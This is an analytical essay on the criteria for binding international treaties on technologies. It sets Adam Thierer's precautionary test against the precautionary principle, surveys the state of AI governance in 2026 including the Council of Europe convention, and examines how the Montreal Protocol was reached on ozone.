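# When a Technology's Dangers Justify a Treaty: Criteria for Binding International Action

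## General-purpose technologies, treaties and informal governance

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving and that people use across most of an economy. Electricity and computing are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence is now usually included. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. States have made treaties about a few particular uses of general-purpose technologies, but never one against electricity or lasers as a whole. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but did not restrict the use of lasers in eye surgery, surveying or military rangefinders. There is no agreement on which other uses warrant a treaty. Proposed criteria differ mainly in how much harm they require, and how much proof of it. One of the strictest proposals comes from the American policy analyst Adam Thierer,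 who would allow precautionary restrictions only against a harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

### Why states regulate uses

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept its usual definition in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads through many sectors, can be improved for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it. The last trait matters most for law, because most of the uses come late and from people other than the inventors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not run half their machinery on electric motors until about 1920. A diplomat who wanted to regulate electricity in 1882 would have known about lamps and the telegraph but could not have foreseen radio, domestic refrigeration or the computer.

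The law on electricity regulates its uses and side effects. National codes cover wiring and appliances. A League of Nations convention of 1923 dealt with transmitting power across borders, and the Minamata Convention of 2013 controls mercury emissions from sources including coal-fired power stations. The law on computing developed in a similar way. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer system or damaging data, but it does not restrict computers themselves. The closest thing to an international control on computers is probably the Wassenaar Arrangement, a legally non-binding agreement under which about forty countries coordinate their export licences for sensitive goods, including certain high-performance computers.

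The pattern has an economic explanation. A restriction on the underlying technology affects every use, so if one use in a thousand is dangerous, a ban also blocks the other 999, and the states that benefit most from those uses have a strong reason not to join. Banning only the dangerous use sacrifices far less, but the treaty must define that use precisely enough to separate it from similar harmless ones.

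AI fits this pattern less well than electricity does. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) is about a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because the techniques either have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. Red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that states agree must never be allowed, have a better record, but somebody has to specify the harm. Maas proposes a third object of regulation, the capabilities of a system. This makes sense for AI but would not for electricity, because a single AI model can have a dangerous ability alongside many harmless ones, while a power station is not especially suited to any one dangerous use.

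### What makes an international rule binding

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described rules as more or less binding along three dimensions. Obligation is whether states have accepted the rule as a legal duty, rather than only a norm of good conduct. Precision is how exactly the rule describes the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is whether states have authorized a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rule. Hard law is high on all three, and law becomes softer as any of them weakens.

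Under that scheme, a vague treaty with no court to apply it is already fairly soft. More commonly, soft law has a narrower meaning and covers only norms, standards, declarations and codes that create expectations but no legal obligation. A framework convention lies between a detailed treaty and soft law in this narrower sense. It is a binding treaty, but it sets only general duties at first and leaves the specific limits to later protocols.

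| Form | Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty with specific limits | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Binding | High: a definition of the banned weapons, lists of chemicals, deadlines for destroying stocks | A standing organisation inspects declared sites |
| Framework convention | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | Binding | Low: duties to cooperate and do research, no limit on any chemical | A conference of the parties, which can adopt protocols |
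| Soft law | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) | None in law | Mixed: broad principles with policy advice | None; states report on their own progress |

The ozone case shows how a framework convention can lead to binding limits. The 1985 convention did not require states to cut production of any chemical. Two years later its parties agreed the Montreal Protocol, which scheduled a halving of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and they have tightened it repeatedly since. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and an exception to the rule that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis. The risk of starting with a framework convention is that states never agree the protocols, or that the states most important to their success do not join.

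Treaties are slow at every stage. Governments negotiate a text, sign it, and then ratify it, which means giving formal consent to be bound, usually after a vote in parliament. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. Changing a treaty can be as hard as making one. In December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change adopted an amendment with emission targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment also had to be ratified, and it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

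For AI, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that binding conventions would be impossible on many issues in the short and medium term. It predicted that progress would begin with non-binding agreements and declarations, which existing and new organisations could gradually build into their work. Abbott and Snidal had given a more general reason for starting with soft law. A state that does not yet know what burdens a rule will impose risks less by accepting one it can leave or reinterpret, and it can learn from the experience before committing itself.

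The drawback of informal governance is that a state can ignore it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Russia's, agreed that no state should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate its legal obligations. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. The same month, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Ukraine could cite the report, but the report created no new legal claim and no body to hear one.

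Soft law still has an effect, because its wording often turns up later in binding texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the definition of an AI system in the only existing AI treaty follows a formulation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The OECD had developed that wording for a set of non-binding principles.

### Acting early and acting late

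Slowness matters more because governments often cannot see dangers coming. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say how it should change. By the time the effects are plain, investment, habits and laws have formed around it and made change expensive, a condition called lock-in. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923 over the objections of some public-health doctors, who had little proof of harm at the time. It remained on sale for cars in at least one country until 2021.

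Governments have acted both too soon and too late on new technologies. Chesterman's example of acting too soon is the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the United States fell behind in the field. The example of acting too late is social media, where two decades of inaction preceded the present struggle over its harms. Collingridge advised against relying heavily on forecasts and preferred decisions that are easy to correct. This advice is difficult to apply to treaties, which states value partly because they are hard to undo.

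One response to the dilemma is the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to wait. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the weak form of the principle, and it requires less than its supporters and critics tend to assume. It applies only if the threat is serious enough and the remedy is worth its cost, so a government that doubts the threat is serious, or thinks the remedy too expensive, can do nothing and remain consistent with it.

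The strong form moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity, as in the Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in 1998. If tests on a new product neither show harm nor rule it out, the weak form lets a government restrict the product, while the strong form keeps it off the market until the maker shows it is safe. Most countries already treat medicines this way, and at least one treaty has a similar structure. The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea forbids dumping any waste that is not on a short approved list.

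The strong form is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology as a whole because, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition implies, other people invent most of the uses years later, and the original innovator cannot prove those uses safe. The demand for proof at least makes sense for one defined use. Thierer's test is at the opposite extreme from the strong form. It puts the burden on whoever wants the restriction, and it requires five properties together, whereas Principle 15 requires only that the damage be serious *or* irreversible.

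### AI at the end of 2026

International rules on AI are almost all soft law. They include the OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for companies, and the declaration from that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that a UNESCO recommendation commits governments politically but not legally. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

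The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the only binding instrument among the international AI instruments it surveys, while *What Does AI Success Look Like?* describes it as non-binding as of March 2026. The first description refers to the type of instrument and the second to its legal effect. The second still holds because the convention has not yet entered into force.

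The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, as LexBlog explains. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other ratification was known by early December. Its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the first days of December, the convention could not have taken effect before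 April 2027.

Signing has some legal weight. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of hard law but for now mostly signals support. The article attributes the delay partly to procedure, since ratification can take a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules. It also suggests that governments may be wary of the conference of the parties, which the convention would set up once in force to interpret it and follow its implementation. That forum could limit their freedom to act while competitors hold back.

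Once in force, the convention would still score low on two of Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions. The conference of the parties is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The duties are also broad. Many articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards a general aim such as transparency or accountability (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must apply the convention to their public authorities, but they may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply all the principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

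The preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues, so in principle it could move from general duties to hard limits, as the ozone regime did. It does not yet focus on the uses of AI that alarm people most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that the convention addresses AI systems in general and creates no obligation aimed at the capabilities of general-purpose models. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

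## The proposed test and the case for a high bar

Thierer developed his test for American regulators and only later applied it to international agreements. It grew out of a view he calls permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will follow. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) used this view to criticise domestic regulation, such as taxi commissions' attempts to stop Uber and a federal order against marketing a home genetic test. His publishers share his outlook. The Mercatus Center, which published the book, describes itself as a source of market-oriented ideas, and the R Street Institute, where he now works, is a Washington think tank that favours light regulation.

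### How the wording developed

The 2014 edition does not appear to contain the list of adjectives. It has a narrower exception, for practices that could do extreme harm and directly threaten people's physical well-being, and describes such cases as extremely rare in American law. Readers then kept asking when precaution would be justified. Thierer (2016) answered in the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* that a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm could require at least a light version of the precautionary principle. A table in the same passage adds "highly probable", so all five terms date from 2016.

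He defines the terms mostly by giving their opposites. Only the first two columns below are his. The last column lists harms that fit neither description well.

| Precaution might make sense | Precaution generally does not | Hard to place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly probable | Highly improbable | An accident with a one-in-ten chance of happening |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) | A bank failure that wipes out people's savings |
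| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline | A dam that engineers expect to fail within ten years |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable | An oil spill that takes decades to clear |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial | A factory explosion that kills fifty people |

Thierer (2023) brought the test to global governance in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a June 2023 study for R Street. He called precautionary restraints "most justifiable" against harms with the same five properties, but he added a sixth, a direct threat to life and limb, and joined the list with "or". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, from about 2025, he joined the five terms with "and". A harm might qualify under the first version just by being irreversible, but hardly any harm would qualify if it had to meet all the criteria at once.

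Thierer does not always keep to the list. In 2016 he accepted that the case for prudence is easier to make for genetic experimentation and human cloning, because they raise the question of what it means to be human. In 2023 he accepted that precaution may be needed against pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. The harm from such policing would be mainly to liberty and privacy, and a government could end it by switching the system off, so it would probably fail a test that requires physical and irreversible damage. The list works better as a description of the clearest cases than as a complete rule.

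### Why the burden falls on whoever wants the restriction

Thierer's argument begins with the default that a new technology's makers may go ahead while its effects are uncertain. He values this freedom for its own sake, but most of his case is about its consequences.

Restrictions do harm that nobody sees. The US government long barred commercial use of the network that became the internet. As Thierer tells it, the people who imposed the ban meant well and probably could not imagine what it was preventing. Online commerce and mass use of email came only after the network opened to business in the early 1990s. Waiting for permission can also do harm, even when regulators eventually grant it. Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company, spent 18 months getting the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that the rules for telephone companies did not apply to it. By its former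 lawyer's account, Skype, which had not waited for approval, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed.

Thierer next draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial until its outcome is known prevents people from learning the outcome. It also preserves dangers that the new technology might have reduced. People also adapt to new technologies. Thierer points out that cameras, caller identification and Gmail all caused alarm over privacy when they were new, and that most people soon accepted them.

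If restriction has hidden harms and experiment produces knowledge, a mistaken ban is worse than it looks, and a mistaken permission can often be corrected. Thierer therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. By 2016 he had made this burden fairly specific, asking regulators to compare costs and benefits, to try education and other non-regulatory remedies first, and to check that the regulation itself would not create a catastrophic risk. For harms that occur, he relies mainly on the courts and existing consumer law.

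This is a good argument for the technologies he had in mind, because a bad taxi app or an intrusive email service does limited damage and its users can leave. But his examples are mostly alarms that faded, and he does not compare them with a systematic count of alarms that proved justified. People also learned from the experiment with leaded petrol, but it took decades, and the children who breathed the exhaust had not agreed to take part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

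The best published reply to the burden of proof itself is the philosopher Carl Cranor's "Asymmetric Information, the Precautionary Principle, and Burdens of Proof" (1999), which argued that the makers of a substance usually know far more about it than the public does. If the law allows the product until a regulator proves harm, the makers have little reason to look for harm and the regulator may never obtain the proof, so a product whose dangers are unknown stays legal just as a safe one does.

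Thierer would ask regulators for a showing very similar to the one American law required under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Chemicals already on the market could stay there unless the Environmental Protection Agency showed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent about ten years on its case against asbestos, already a well-known cause of cancer, and in 1989 it banned most products containing it. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome remedies.

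In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made a related proposal for AI, which they called "unlawfulness by default." Developers would have to show that a system is, for example, accurate and not discriminatory before putting it on the market. Thierer objects that such a mandate would greatly limit innovation. But Malgieri and Pasquale would presume only high-risk systems unlawful, and they suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. Their proposal is much narrower than requiring every developer to prove every product harmless.

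Thierer would probably reply to Cranor that liability gives firms a reason to investigate first, since they expect to pay for the damage they cause. This works if victims can identify the firm and the firm can pay. It fails for a catastrophe, because the damage would exceed any company's assets. Liability is weaker still between states, because an international court can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. When Thierer moved his test from domestic to global policy, he kept the high bar but lost most of the legal remedies that had made it reasonable at home. But a treaty is much harder to repeal than a regulation, so there is reason to want strong evidence before signing one. I find it hard to say which consideration matters more in general, and the answer may well differ from one use to another.

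### A second hurdle: whether control would work

In the 2023 study, Thierer also asks how practical any plan for global control is and whether it could create a different and even bigger danger. The five adjectives cover neither question. A proposed treaty must therefore meet two requirements, one about the harm and one about the workability of the control.

Killer robots, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, come closest to meeting the first. Thierer writes that everyone would agree the risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and he grants that some precautionary regulation may be required. He leaves out "immediate" and "highly probable", although he also describes killer robots as one of the most immediately concerning classes of autonomous weapon. But not everyone agrees about the harm, since Thierer himself reports the argument that autonomous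 weapons could strike more precisely than soldiers do and save civilian lives.

Killer robots have trouble clearing the second hurdle. Drones are physical objects that governments can track, and Thierer thinks international accords could, in theory, somewhat limit their sale. But the same technology has many civilian uses, several military powers had already rejected a ban, and states can sign a treaty and then cheat. He concludes that unenforceable treaties are unlikely to be a meaningful constraint. Even where a use is dangerous enough to warrant precaution, he adds, soft-law approaches "may be the only options available".

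He treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, almost entirely as a problem of workability. He does not go through the five adjectives to ask whether it would be catastrophic or how probable that is. Instead he gives several reasons why limits on it, and on the computing power used to develop it, would fail:

- Computer code is intangible and moves easily, and people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware.
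- Uranium has few uses, so inspectors can look for it. Data and computing power have an almost endless number of legitimate uses.
- Governments want more computing power. In March 2023, the month of an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, Britain published a plan that included £900 million for research computing.
- Reliable enforcement would take worldwide surveillance of research, which no international body could run and which could itself become a tool of repression.

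The argument about hardware is the weakest. It relies on a 2016 article, and people could not train the leading models of 2023 on home computers. Training them took data centres full of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Thierer reports that the United States had begun restricting sales of such chips to China, and he accepts that narrow export controls can be useful. His case is much stronger against a worldwide cap on computing power that every major state would have to accept. In the later interview with the R Street Institute, he called efforts to limit computing power a "war on computation" and compared them to the overregulation of nuclear energy.

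The argument from government spending is also less decisive than it looks. The spending shows what governments wanted in 2023, but states have sometimes agreed to limit things they were spending heavily on. Thierer notes that the world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He gives international efforts some of the credit, but points out that nobody can separate their effect from that of the weapons' high cost.

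A workability test is sensible, since a treaty that the important states ignore may restrain only the states that obey it. But workability depends partly on the harm. Governments accept intrusive inspections when they are frightened enough, so a judgement that control is unworkable can go out of date as the danger becomes clearer.

### What Thierer recommends instead

Thierer mainly recommends constant communication between governments, companies and researchers. He looks for an AI equivalent of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War. He also cites a summit on military AI at The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint call to action. He admits that the text won wide support by avoiding sweeping commitments and left each country free to interpret it to suit its own security needs.

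Soft law from many overlapping bodies, an arrangement known as polycentric governance, comes next. His model is the internet, whose engineers developed technical standards through "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement and systems that worked in practice. Professional associations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers already write standards for AI, and companies can enforce them through their supply chains. Internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a company that ignores one may find that its product cannot connect to anyone else's. The comparison is weaker for military norms, since an army that ignores a norm against a weapon may gain an advantage.

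Thierer supports committees to coordinate the many bodies that could otherwise duplicate each other's work. He also suggests a new international body that could audit AI systems and give seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. He would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which he classes as "quangos", or quasi-autonomous nongovernmental organisations. This is a mistake, and it matters because they are his best examples of informal governance. States created both organisations by treaty, and the atomic agency's inspectors rely on binding agreements with the countries they visit.

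Thierer expects small groups of states to fill some of the gaps, because they can move faster than the United Nations. One example is Digital Nations, a group of ten governments that share expertise on a voluntary basis. Another is the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), which published principles on technology in 2021. Neither includes China, and the Digital Nations work on responsible AI leaves out national security and defence. Such groups could set good practice among friendly governments, but they are badly placed to restrain an arms race. He also wants AI developers to watch for dangers and report them, since they will often be the first to notice.

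Thierer does not claim that all this would be enough. Without effective multilateral enforcement, he expects that some states may act alone or in pairs. His example is Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and also infected systems outside Iran. It was probably the work of the United States and Israel. Thierer thinks it could become a template for attacks on a rival's AI capabilities, and warns that such attacks could escalate into wider conflict. Any decision about a treaty should weigh that danger against the innovation a treaty would hold back.

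## Tangible harm: what counts as evidence

"Tangible" can describe either a harm or the evidence for it. Thierer uses it to mean physical harm. That definition sets no standard of proof, since a cancer that scientists forecast for 2060 is as physical as one that a surgeon removes today. But people also use "tangible evidence" to mean evidence they can see, and a government that reads the criterion this way will wait until there are victims before it acts.

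Some treaties cover mental harm as well as physical harm. The Genocide Convention of 1948 includes serious mental harm, and the 1984 Convention against Torture applies to severe suffering "whether physical or mental". For a new technology, though, the standard of proof usually matters more than the type of harm, because most of the dangers that lead people to propose a treaty are physical and have not happened yet.

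### Four grades of evidence

The strongest evidence is harm that people have already suffered and that investigators have traced to its cause. A few victims may be enough if the injury is unusual. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* cites the drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP as examples. Regulators acted promptly on each after only four to seven people had developed a very rare cancer or, with DBCP, reduced sperm counts.

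Harm demonstrated in a test is usually weaker evidence than harm that has already happened. The test might be a toxicity trial on animals, or an evaluation in which an AI system does something dangerous. At least one treaty accepts such results. A state that wants the Stockholm Convention of 2001 to cover another long-lasting pollutant may submit either evidence of actual damage or toxicity data that indicate the potential for it. But a test can miss harms that the testers did not think to look for. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, through the usual industrial tests and declared them completely safe. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator on ozone, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that nobody had considered what the gases might do thirty miles above the ground.

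Scientists can also predict a harm nobody has yet observed if they accept the mechanism that would cause it and understand the steps well enough to calculate the result. The prediction is no more certain than its least certain step, and it can be too low as well as too high.

Analogy is the weakest grade of evidence. It means inferring that a technology is dangerous because it resembles something known to be harmful. The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed it last among nine features that help show whether one thing causes another. He thought that after thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. An analogy can therefore reduce how much other evidence a decision needs, but it is weak by itself because any two technologies also differ in ways that may matter. These grades are only a rough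 guide, since a well-understood mechanism can be better evidence than a badly designed test.

The law often allows action before any harm has been suffered, which a strict reading of "tangible" would rule out. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets a member act on "available pertinent information" when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In a 1998 case on mad cow disease, the European Court of Justice held that institutions need not wait until a risk to health is fully apparent. These precedents give only limited support for a treaty, because a treaty is harder to undo than the measures they allow.

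Thierer does not seem to require victims either. In 2023 he called the risks of killer robots tangible, when reports of their use in combat were still few and disputed. His criterion can reasonably be read as covering physical harm that has occurred, that a sound test has demonstrated, or that follows from a mechanism most of the relevant scientists accept, but not harm supported by analogy alone.

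### Do treaties need a disaster?

If states make treaties only after a disaster, they demand more proof in practice than this reading suggests. Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres and Passchendaele.

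States had agreed to limit chemical weapons before the first large gas attack. In 1899, Germany, France and other states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, but this did not prevent the attack at Ypres in 1915.

The atomic case also shows the limits of a crisis, since the bombings led governments to negotiate but did not determine what they would accept. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts for students, includes a study of the American plan of 1946 for a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its own reactors. The study attributes the plan's support largely to fear of the bomb and the experience of the war, but that support did not last. The agency that states eventually founded in 1957 had inspectors but owned no mines.

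Chesterman starts with existing institutions and looks back for a crisis behind each. A fairer test would include crises that produced no treaty, such as the financial crash of 2008, after which regulators agreed on new banking standards that do not bind states under international law. It would also include treaties that came before any disaster, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The military analyst Paul Scharre argues that an early ban can be easier because states are not yet sure the weapon is useful, but adds that states often do not understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it in battle.

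A disaster can speed up negotiations, as Chernobyl did for the rules on reporting nuclear accidents. It is harder to tell whether states will accept costly limits without one. The Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman treats as an exception, is the best case for examining this because the record of what governments knew when they signed it is unusually good.

### What governments knew about ozone

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about how CFCs could destroy this ozone. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction, which lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

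Some steps had better support than others. Chemists could measure the reaction between chlorine and ozone in a laboratory, and doctors had already linked sunlight to skin cancer. But only computer models could estimate how much ozone the world would lose. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers were more worried and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays.

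The case then appeared to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent. Members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by 1982.

This was roughly the state of knowledge in March 1985, when 20 states signed the Vienna Convention. They had a plausible mechanism, uncertain forecasts and no observed loss. The convention did not control the chemicals, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that this disappointed many people.

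In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s, a drop no model had predicted. They suggested chlorine was responsible but had not proved it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) overstates how settled the matter was when it describes their paper as a finding that CFCs were to blame. According to Benedick, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, and it could have had natural causes. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) recounts that more than 100 scientists went to Antarctica in August 1987 in an urgent effort to find the cause.

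When states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level. But emissions were rising, and a large international assessment had concluded in 1986 that continued growth would eventually destroy much more ozone.

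The proof came after countries had signed the treaty. About two weeks later, the expedition announced preliminary results, which showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic hole. It also found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* puts that decline at 1.7 to 3 per cent. The US Senate had approved the treaty the day before the panel reported.

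Benedick concludes that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. He has reason to stress the foresight of a treaty he negotiated, but documents from the time support him. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body, sent President Reagan a memorandum on the American negotiating position. The council based the case for action on models, which led most scientists to expect significant depletion by 2040, and on a cost-benefit analysis. It admitted that its members disagreed about the reliability of the science, and it did not mention the Antarctic hole.

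The hole arguably still mattered. States agreed to limit CFCs only after its discovery, which IISD says spurred them on, and *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* lists it among the reasons for growing public concern. The hole probably made politicians take the forecasts more seriously, even though scientists could not yet explain it. But nobody could identify a person it had injured. Pielke observes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Americans did not feel especially strongly about ozone compared with other environmental issues. If alarming measurements count as a crisis, the claim that treaties need a crisis is much easier to defend, but it no longer means that people must suffer first.

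### The explanation from self-interest

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a different explanation for Montreal's success. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) he argues that the United States led because it expected to gain enormously, and that it would have gained even if no other country had joined. He relies on estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with money in 1985 dollars:

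| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | None | None | 15.7% | 50% |
| US acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100. On these figures, acting alone was still worthwhile because it would have delayed the loss and prevented many cancers in the meantime. A treaty would have more than doubled the benefits at no extra cost, so the United States had a reason to bring others in and little reason to cheat. For the world as a whole, the benefits exceeded the costs by a smaller margin. Sunstein's estimates, which build on the Government of Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997*, put the global benefits at about $1.1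 trillion and the costs at $235 billion.

The EPA favoured strong controls, so its numbers should be treated with care. But the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which was sceptical at first, reached a similar conclusion before Reagan decided. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memorandum for the council, Moore (1987) calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Moore valued those lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. The National Security Archive believes this analysis must have played a major role in Reagan's decision to overrule the opponents in his cabinet, though it also credits lobbying by his secretary of state.

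Europe's behaviour is the best evidence for Sunstein's argument, which Orszag and Dinan (2008) summarise in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* as a contrast between what each country thought it stood to gain or lose at home. European governments had access to the same science as the Americans, yet they called for "wait and learn" and accused the Americans of scaremongering, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the disagreement. Britain was a major exporter of CFCs, while American firms had already lost most of the aerosol market and were making progress on substitutes. The two sides later reversed their positions on climate change.

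But this explanation from self-interest still depends on evidence. Moore took his death toll from model projections, and there would have been no benefits if the chemistry had been wrong. The decision needed little certainty, however. By his figures, the benefits were about 100 times the costs, so the freeze and first cut would have been worthwhile even with a one-in-a-hundred chance that the projections were right. A more expensive remedy would have needed better evidence. Thierer's test ignores this trade-off because it requires the same tangibility whatever the remedy costs.

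The calculation was also partly altruistic, since many of the people the treaty would protect had not been born. Economists normally give future benefits less weight than present ones, but DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials recognised this as an ethical question and adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Discounting future benefits more steeply would have made the same forecast look less urgent.

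Evidence had more influence on what happened after 1987. In March 1988 DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, but it reversed its position three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported. In 1990, with the European Community now convinced, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs. Better substitutes also helped. Still, countries agreed to a treaty that halved production on the basis of a prediction, and moved to a full ban only after scientists had found actual damage.

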